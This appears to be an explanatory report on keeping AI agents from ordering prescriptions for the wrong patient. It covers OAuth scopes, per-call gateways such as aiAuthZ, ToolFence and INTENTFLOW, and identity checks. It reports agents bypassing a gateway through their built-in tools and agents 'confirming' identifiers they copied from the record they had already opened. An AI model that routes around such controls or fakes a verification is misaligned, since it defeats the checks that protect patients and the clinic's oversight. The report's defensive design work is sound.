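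The scope is also broader than the task, because `patient/MedicationRequest.c` allows any medication order on Maria's record. In HL7's example, an app that adds blood pressure readings must also have permission to add other kinds of observation.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, offer a way to be more specific. The application describes what it wants to do in a field called `authorization_details`, and the authorization server attaches the approved version to the token. For Maria, it might read:

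```
"authorization_details": [{
   "type": "prescription_renewal",
   "actions": ["create"],
   "identifier": "Patient/48213",
   "medicine": "Warfarin 3 mg tablets",
   "quantity": 28,
   "repeats": 2}]
```

With these details, the record server could refuse an order for 5 mg tablets as well as one for patient 48231. The agent doesn't have to supply the identifier. In one of the standard's examples, an application requests permission to read a medical record without having its number. The user chooses the record through the authorization server, which then adds the number to the approved details.

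This precision takes more work. The standard has a few common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`, but the renewal type and its medicine fields are invented for this example, and a clinic would have to agree on them with its software suppliers. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two sets of details, so someone also has to write the comparison rules that the servers apply. A patient-level scope is a more realistic first step for most clinics.

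Biometric Update points out that neither OAuth standard settles what a person may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it. In Vuppala's design, the user's confirmation covers a single request and expires if unused. If the reply is lost and the agent resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new. A prescription needs the same protection, since an agent that never received the success code might order the warfarin twice.

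The standards for agents are also unfinished. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that OAuth has fields such as `act` but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across its different kinds of token. Products from different suppliers may therefore be unable to interpret each other's delegated tokens.

### A gateway between the agent and the records

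A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call and decides whether it may go ahead. Adding one requires no change to the record server. Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should make this decision at every call rather than once, when they give the agent a credential. After reviewing 89 sources, they named enforcement at each call as one of two main unsolved problems.

Researchers published three such systems in the second half of 2026, designed mainly to stop outsiders from redirecting an agent. Maria's order went wrong without any outsider, so her clinic needs to know whether a gateway would detect a wrong number that came from the clinic's own records.

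*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gateway on a machine that the agent can't control. Every message from a user carries a signature made with that user's secret key. The gateway verifies the signature, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The gateway then applies fixed rules about who may use which tool, with what arguments and how often. Rules about arguments alone blocked four of nine reconstructed incidents. The other five involved tools that the agent's owner was allowed to use but the person giving the instruction was not. Rules that also used the sender's identity blocked all nine.

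The argument rules in aiAuthZ cover file locations, web addresses, message recipients and the size of what the agent writes. They don't cover patient numbers, so the order for 48231 would pass once the clinic had permitted renewals. The clinic would have to add a rule that the patient number must belong to the verified sender. That rule is easy to write because the gateway has already identified the sender.

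*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. The model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It lists the calls the task needs, how many times the agent may make each one, and where every sensitive value must come from. Some values have to match the request or a trusted record exactly, while others only have to appear in the result of a named tool. Ordinary software then checks each call against the list. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, another model, kept apart from the agent, decides whether to allow it.

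Maria typed no number, so the outcome would depend on the rule the model wrote for `patient_id`. If the number had to match the one in her session, ToolFence would block 48231. But the model might reasonably write that the number had to come from the `find_patient` search, and then the order would pass, because 48231 was in the search result. If an agent instead tried to order warfarin for both women, the limit on the number of calls would block the second order.

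*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses this weakness. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, but the user never asked for that address. The paper's system, INTENTFLOW, compares each value with what the user authorized, which a language model extracts from the request. A directory prepared by hand turns phrases like "my manager" into a particular address.

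One test covered 50 cases of this kind, in which the wrong value came from trusted material. A check on sources alone let all 50 wrong calls through. INTENTFLOW blocked them all and allowed all 50 legitimate requests in the same test. A cruder check, which accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request, also blocked every wrong call but rejected 16 of the legitimate requests.

Maria's "my warfarin" is much like "my manager". If the directory linked the signed-in user to 48213, INTENTFLOW would block a call using 48231. Without that link, INTENTFLOW would block the call or ask Maria, depending on its settings. In a test with hard-to-resolve server addresses, only 14 of 30 legitimate requests succeeded when the system blocked every doubtful call. Asking the user raised this to 28, but the researchers assumed that users always answered correctly, whereas the simulated customers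 in the shop test often confirmed the wrong account.

| | Kodathala's aiAuthZ | Li and colleagues' ToolFence | Ameur and colleagues' INTENTFLOW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it verifies | The sender's signature, role and arguments | That each sensitive value has a permitted source or exact value | That each value that sets the target is one the user authorized |
| Use of another model | None | Writes the rules and reviews missing steps | Extracts what the user authorized |
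| Effect on legitimate work | Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% | Completed tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3% | Blocked 0 of 200 ordinary requests and 4 of 50 hard ones |
| Wrong calls allowed | 0 of 7 | 5 of 285 | 24 of 200 in the main test |
| Added time | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision | About 4 seconds per task | 63.6 milliseconds per decision (median), plus the extraction |

The columns don't support a ranking, because each team used its own tests and none of them involved patient records. Some figures also look better or worse than they should. The fall in aiAuthZ's completed tasks came entirely from one legitimate payment to a new payee, so that test can have included only about five legitimate tasks. Its time per decision covers only the rule check, not the network trip that a gateway on another machine adds.

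In one test, ToolFence rejected none of the 227 legitimate calls and allowed five wrong ones. All five came from a single task in which the user's own request contained the wrong account number. ToolFence used its reviewing model about 0.9 times per task.

INTENTFLOW's 24 failures all involved the content of a message, event or file, and none sent anything to the wrong recipient. But the researchers gave the system a correct list of what the user had authorized. When a model extracted the list instead, none of 400 decisions changed, although Ameur and colleagues caution that their benchmark is not a demanding test of this step. The system also has to know which arguments determine the target. When it inferred them from the tools' descriptions, it missed 25.9% of them, so a clinic should explicitly declare that `patient_id` determines the target.

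All three gateways would need a trusted link between Maria and 48213, which her session already provides. In a portal where patients act only for themselves, a fixed check that the session's number matches the call's number would be enough, with no second model to misread the request. The model-based systems are more useful when the request concerns someone other than the signed-in person, but a model that misreads such a request could get the patient wrong.

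A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. The safest arrangement is to store the service account's credential on the gateway, so that the agent has no other way to reach the records.

### The four forms of error under each remedy

The table assumes that the clinic covers every tool, that the token is limited to the signed-in patient, and that the gateway compares each patient number with the session.

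| Form of error | Number filled in from the session | Token for one patient | Gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented identifier | The model supplies no identifier | The server refuses it | The gateway refuses it |
| Altered identifier | The model supplies no identifier | The server refuses it | The gateway refuses it |
| Another person's identifier | The model supplies no identifier | The server refuses it | The gateway refuses it |
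| Unfounded belief about who is speaking | Other records stay closed, but the agent may describe the open one as someone else's | The server refuses calls for other records | The gateway refuses calls for other records |

When the error is in the number itself, filling in the number gets Maria her tablets. The other two remedies stop the wrong order but leave her without a renewal until someone tries again.

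Having the application fill in the number becomes the worse option when the agent is mistaken about who is speaking. In the earlier case, the agent mistakes a daughter for her father. With a token or a gateway, the agent's call for the father's record fails, which at least signals that something is wrong. If the application fills in the number, the call succeeds and returns the daughter's results, which the agent may read out as her father's. A renewal is riskier still, because his tablets could go on her record unless the tool first checks her record for a doctor's approval.

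A clinic can combine the remedies by having the application fill in the number and the server require a patient-level token. Then, if a developer forgets to fix one tool, the server will refuse its call rather than accept a wrong order.

### When the session is wrong or not enough

No combination of these measures helps if the session identifies the wrong patient. If another patient asks for thyroid tablets in the session Maria left open on the waiting-room tablet, the application fills in Maria's identifier, 48213. The token covers 48213 and the gateway finds that the numbers match, so every part of the system accepts the wrong identifier. If staff linked Maria's login to record 48231 when they created her account, every request she makes has the same problem.

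Requiring a doctor's approval on the record would probably stop the thyroid order, since Maria has no approval for that drug. Vuppala recommends that riskier requests also require a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or face check. This would stop the stranger at the tablet, but it wouldn't help with the wrongly linked account, because Maria would pass the check and still reach the other woman's record.

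Some older record systems may accept only a service account, which rules out patient-level tokens. The clinic can still fill in the number and put a gateway in front of the server. The server's log will then name only the service account, so the gateway has to keep its own record of who asked for what. Kodathala's gateway links its log entries so that later changes to them can be detected. However, it holds a copy of each user's secret key and could in principle produce a user's signature itself. The log is therefore good evidence for the clinic but weaker evidence for a patient suing the clinic.

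If the signed-in person is allowed to see many patients' records, their token doesn't identify which patient a call concerns. A nurse's token with a `user/` scope would be valid for both women called Maria Gonzalez. If the nurse has one patient's chart open, HL7's standard lets the record system give the agent that patient's ID when it starts and issue a token for that record alone. But if the nurse asks about several patients by name in one conversation, something other than the sign-in has to establish which patient each call concerns.

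## Checking the patient when one person may act for many

When a pharmacist, ward nurse or carer may act for several patients, the agent can pick the wrong patient without exceeding anyone's permissions.

### The pharmacist's request

Suppose Maria Gonzalez, patient 48213, goes to her pharmacy instead of using the portal. Her doctor has messaged the pharmacy to approve another 28 warfarin tablets with two repeats. The pharmacist signs in to the clinic's agent and types, "Maria Gonzalez's doctor has approved a warfarin renewal. Her postcode is 4021. Please send the prescription." Both women called Maria Gonzalez use this pharmacy. The agent searches, receives record 48231 and a count of two, and writes the order for 48231.

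By now the clinic has replaced the service account with delegated tokens. Its servers check the order as follows:

1. The pharmacist's sign-in is genuine. Pass.
2. The token names the agent as a party that may act for the pharmacist. Pass.
3. Pharmacists may file renewals that a doctor has approved. Pass.
4. Patient 48231 is a customer of this pharmacy. Pass.

All four results are correct. Next week the pharmacist may need to renew a prescription for the other Maria, and a rule that refused 48231 today would also refuse that request.

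Authorization checks whether the signed-in person may act for the patient the agent chose, but the order is right only if that patient is the intended one. If a patient may act only for herself, any choice that passes the check is also the right one. If a pharmacist may act for 400 customers, the agent could choose any of the 399 wrong ones and still pass.

The pharmacist knows which Maria is at the counter and probably has her date of birth on another screen, but the agent received only a name and a postcode. To prevent the error, the clinic has to make the check use some of what the pharmacist knows.

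### Two identifiers from two places

Nurses faced this problem long before software agents did. A nurse may give medicine to anyone on the ward, so permissions don't prevent one patient from getting another's tablets. The usual safeguard is to check two patient identifiers every time. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which apply from January 2026 to the US hospitals it accredits, require at least two identifiers, such as a record number and a telephone number, and exclude room numbers.

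The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* for nursing homes explain that the purpose of checking identity is first to establish that this is the person the treatment is meant for, and then to match the treatment to that person. At a bedside, the nurse asks the patient for her name and date of birth and compares the answers with the order. Because the answers come from the patient and the order comes from the doctor, a mix-up will usually produce a mismatch.

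An agent can appear to follow this rule without checking anything. Suppose its prompt requires it to confirm two identifiers before every order. It opens record 48231, reads the name and date of birth, and puts them in a confirmation that the server compares with record 48231. They match, as they would for any record the agent had opened. Comparing the record with the pharmacist's message doesn't help either, because the agent used the name and postcode in that message to find the record. Like the later checks on Maria's original order, this check can expose the error only if one of the compared values comes from another source.

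People can defeat the rule in the same way. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest revision of a US government guide for hospitals, which recommends scanning the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving care. But staff can scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, which passes the software's check without confirming who is in the bed.

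### Withholding the record until someone has proved the identity

One way to stop a model from repeating an identifier is not to give it one. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*, described this design for a system that phoned patients about their care. One language model held the conversation, and other models supported it with tasks such as checking medicines. At the start of a call, the main model's input did not contain the patient's date of birth or record number. The check worked like this:

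1. The main model asked to speak to the intended patient.
2. It asked that person for their full name and either a date of birth or a record number.
3. It passed the answers to a separate component, which compared them with the database.
4. If they were wrong, the component reported only that the check had failed. The main model asked again, and ended the call after a few failures.
5. If they were right, the system added the patient's medical details to the main model's input.

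Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to keep the model from revealing medical details to whoever picked up the phone. The design also makes the check independent, since the model can't copy a date of birth it has never received. If the model made one up, it would almost certainly fail the check.

Polaris's task was easier than that of the clinic's agent, because the system was calling a specific patient and only had to establish whether that person had answered. The clinic's agent has the identity of the person asking, but not of the patient the request concerns. The same structure could still help if the pharmacist supplied a date of birth and the separate component used it to choose between the two records.

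Commercial products now also check identity in a separate first step. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) lists conversational identity verification, with a live connection to health records, as generally available in Amazon Connect Health. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a verification agent checks the patient's identity before allowing access to health information. Healthcare Dive reports that health systems can set their own verification requirements.

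AWS advertises on its *Amazon Connect Health* page that patients verify once and then complete several tasks in one call. This is convenient for a caller with one record. If a clinic offered the same service to pharmacists, it would have to repeat the check for every customer a pharmacist mentioned. Otherwise, the first customer's verification would cover the rest.

### Confirmation prompts for doctors

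Hospitals have tested whether a prompt can make people notice that they are ordering for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports the most useful trial for designing such a prompt. Researchers randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two prompts or to none, and the trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions from December 2010 to June 2011.

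They counted the retract-and-reorder events described earlier. Before the trial, they had checked 223 such events and confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders. Columbia University's *Our Impact* page describes what each prompt required:

| Prompt | What the clinician had to do | Change in the odds of an event | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Read the patient's name, gender and age, then click once | 16% lower | 2% to 28% lower |
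| Re-entry | Type the patient's initials, gender and age | 40% lower | 29% to 50% lower |

Re-entry probably worked better because people can click without reading, whereas typing an age requires them to find or remember it. But more than half the errors remained even with re-entry.

Two similar projects had similar results. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth, and near-miss errors fell by 35% over eight weeks. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study at five emergency departments in New York City, where doctors had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Neither project randomly assigned clinicians as Adelman and colleagues did, so other changes in the departments could explain part of each fall.

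The prompts also take time. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds per ordering session in the randomized trial, according to the emergency department project. In the project itself, it added 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for clinicians who were used to it. If each re-entry took 6.6 seconds, a clinic with 200 requests a day would spend 22 minutes a day on them. The New York pause took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error it prevented, which seems more reasonable for a blood thinner than for a hay fever tablet.

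### What carries over to agents

Spector and colleagues report that interruptions caused 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders that clinicians explained in interviews. A doctor who returns to the screen after a phone call still knows which patient she means, so having to type an age can make her notice that the wrong chart is open. The clinic's agent never established which Maria the pharmacist meant. Making it retype the patient's initials, gender and age would not show whether it has the right patient, because it would copy those details accurately from record 48231.

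Re-entry is more promising if the pharmacist types the details, because the pharmacist can get them from the customer. The clinic would have to choose the details carefully, though. The two women share initials (MG) and gender, so the re-entry prompt in the trial could distinguish them only by age.

The 40% reduction is a poor forecast for agents. The doctors had chosen the patient themselves and could see the chart, whereas the pharmacist has left the choice to an agent and may not see the record at all. A prompt could help more in the pharmacist's case, because the pharmacist might be the first person to look at the patient's details. It could also help less, because a pharmacist who expects the agent to get it right may not look closely.

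### Four designs for the pharmacist's request

The clinic could change how the pharmacist makes the request or how the agent handles it. These designs would all use information from outside the agent:

| Design | Error it catches | Cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the patient from the prescription number | The agent picks the wrong patient by name | Works only if there is an earlier prescription | The pharmacist supplies another customer's number |
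| Ask for a detail that separates the candidates | Several patients fit the request | A question and an answer | The search hides a candidate, or the answer is wrong |
| Show the order for approval | Any mistake the pharmacist would recognise | A few seconds for every order | The pharmacist approves by habit |
| Hold the order before sending it | A mistake that someone notices soon afterwards | A delay for every patient | Nobody looks |

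#### Starting from the prescription number

The label on Maria's old tablets has a prescription number. If the pharmacist types "Renew prescription 7716052", ordinary software can fill in the new order from that prescription, no matter how many patients are called Maria Gonzalez. It could also fill in the order from the doctor's approval in the portal.

The pharmacist could still copy a number from the wrong customer's profile or mistype a digit. A check digit would catch most typing errors, and the guide that Weatherford and colleagues describe recommends one for medical record numbers for the same reason.

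This design limits the harm from a wrong number because it can renew a medicine only for someone who has already had it. A wrong number might result in another patient getting a second supply of her own tablets. The other Maria has never had a warfarin prescription, so she couldn't receive one this way unless an earlier mistake had put it on her record. The first Maria would still be without her tablets. The limited harm is a strong reason to prefer this design for renewals, but the design can't help with a patient's first prescription.

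#### Asking for a detail that separates the candidates

If the pharmacist has no prescription number, the clinic's software can search for every matching patient and ask for a detail that differs between them. In the shop test described earlier, checking the street prevented wrong changes without reducing the number of completed tasks. An address won't always distinguish the matching patients, so the software should compare their records before choosing what to ask. For the two Marias, it could ask for a date of birth.

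If births were spread evenly over 80 years, two unrelated people with the same name would share a year of birth once in 80 cases and a full date of birth about once in 29,000, so the full date is worth the extra typing.

The clinic should ask the pharmacist for the date rather than offer one to confirm, since the simulated shoppers often said yes when offered the wrong account. The answer should go straight from the pharmacist's keyboard to the software that compares it with the records. If the agent passes the date as an argument in a tool call, it could fill in the date from a record it has already opened.

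Some training might encourage agents to look up identifying details instead of asking for them. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) tested agents with simulated users who could lose patience and end the conversation if an agent kept asking unnecessary questions. They also used these reactions to select training examples that favour looking things up over asking. That is sensible for an order number or an appointment time, but a date of birth taken from record 48231 can't confirm that the record belongs to the right patient.

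#### Showing the order for approval

The clinic could instead show the pharmacist the finished order, with the patient's name, date of birth and medicine, and wait for approval. Ordinary software should build this screen from the order and the target record. If the agent wrote a summary instead, it might write "warfarin for your customer Maria Gonzalez" and leave out the date of birth that would reveal the mistake.

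An approval screen can catch more kinds of error than a question about identity, including a wrong dose or a medicine the doctor never approved. But because the screen is nearly always right, pharmacists are likely to start approving out of habit. If the agent picks the wrong patient once in 10,000 renewals and a pharmacist approves 40 a day, the pharmacist would see the wrong patient about once every 250 working days. The single-click alert in the trial reduced the odds of an error by only 16%, among doctors whose own error rate was much higher than one in 10,000.

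The clinic could require the pharmacist to type the year of birth from the customer's own label, which would make it harder to approve the screen without reading it. It could also display a warning that another patient has the same name, as the US guide recommends when a search returns several similar names. A photograph may help a pharmacist who knows both women by sight. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.6 million orders, linked photographs to fewer wrong-patient orders with no extra work for clinicians.

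Warning a doctor that the patient has no condition requiring warfarin may do little to prevent wrong-patient orders. Lambert (2022) studied alerts that appeared when a doctor ordered a drug without a matching diagnosis on the record. The rate at which clinicians added diagnoses more than tripled, but wrong-patient orders did not change significantly. In the wrong chart, such an alert could prompt a doctor to add the kind of false diagnosis described earlier.

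#### Holding the order

The clinic could also save the order as a draft and send it to the pharmacy half an hour later unless someone cancels it. In the order data that Spector and colleagues analysed, more than half of the cancellations within 12 hours came in the first 30 minutes. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable delay to start with, although the people in that data were cancelling their own orders, and for many reasons.

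The delay alone achieves nothing, because after Maria's request the agent moves on and the pharmacist serves the next customer. The clinic has to tell someone about the order while it can still be stopped. It could text the phone number on the target record: "We are about to send a warfarin prescription to your pharmacy. Reply NO if you did not expect this." The message would reach the other Maria, who has good reason to reply but might ignore it.

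A half-hour delay matters little to a patient with a week of tablets left, but it could be dangerous for someone who needs an inhaler now. The clinic would therefore need a way to release urgent orders early. Staff who found the delay annoying might then mark every order as urgent.

For a renewal, it seems best to ask for the prescription number first, because the pharmacist usually has it and the software does most of the checking. If the pharmacist doesn't have the number, the clinic could ask for a date of birth. It could then reserve approval screens and delays for dangerous drugs such as warfarin, so that pharmacists see the screens rarely enough to read them.

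### Carers and the one-patient rule

Parents and other carers, like pharmacists, may act for more than one patient, though for far fewer. A mother who has two sons with asthma may sign in and type, "Please renew my son's inhaler." She has permission to act for both boys, so checking her permission won't show which one she means.

A clinic could limit each conversation to one patient. Singh and colleagues include such a rule in their instructions for a simulated agent that books remote medical appointments. The agent must find the patient's ID from an email address, or from a full name and date of birth, even if the caller has already given an ID. Before it books, moves or cancels an appointment, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must refuse requests about any other patient, "unless for aged parents or kids".

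Without that exception, the rule would stop the agent from putting one patient's ID in another patient's order, provided the agent also started each conversation with no memory of the last. But the agent would also have to refuse a request for the mother's second son, and she would have to start again. The exception lets her continue but brings back the risk of a mix-up. The policy doesn't specify how the agent should verify that the other patient is her child, or that she may act for him. It also requires the agent to share medical information only with the authenticated patient, which is hard to reconcile with helping a parent.

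Hospitals have tried a similar restriction on doctors. The US guide used to recommend that record systems display only one patient at a time. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) compared a limit of one open record with a limit of four among 3,356 clinicians. The stricter limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Weatherford and colleagues add that such limits led some clinicians to use a colleague's login or give orders verbally. The guide has dropped the recommendation.

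A one-patient rule may work better for agents than for doctors, because a new conversation can remove the previous patient's number from a model's input, while a doctor can still remember a patient after closing the chart. But the workarounds could be just as bad. A mother who can't ask about both sons from her own account may sign in as each of them, and the clinic's log will then attribute her requests to the boys.

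A better arrangement would keep one patient per conversation but make switching easy. Clinic staff would check which patients the mother may act for and store the list. She would choose a son from a menu, and the application would fill in his number and open a new conversation. When she switched to his brother, the agent would start again without the first boy's details.

She could still tap the wrong name in the clinic's menu. Selecting a neighbouring name from a list caused 10.6% of the wrong-patient orders that clinicians explained to researchers, and brothers usually share a surname and an address. Columbia University describes an inexpensive remedy from a 50-bed intensive care unit for newborns, which had been registering babies under names like "Babygirl Jackson". Staff began to include the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", and put a number in front for twins. The odds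 of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%. The clinic's menu could put each boy's first name and photograph before the shared surname. Neither a photograph nor a date of birth will distinguish identical twins.
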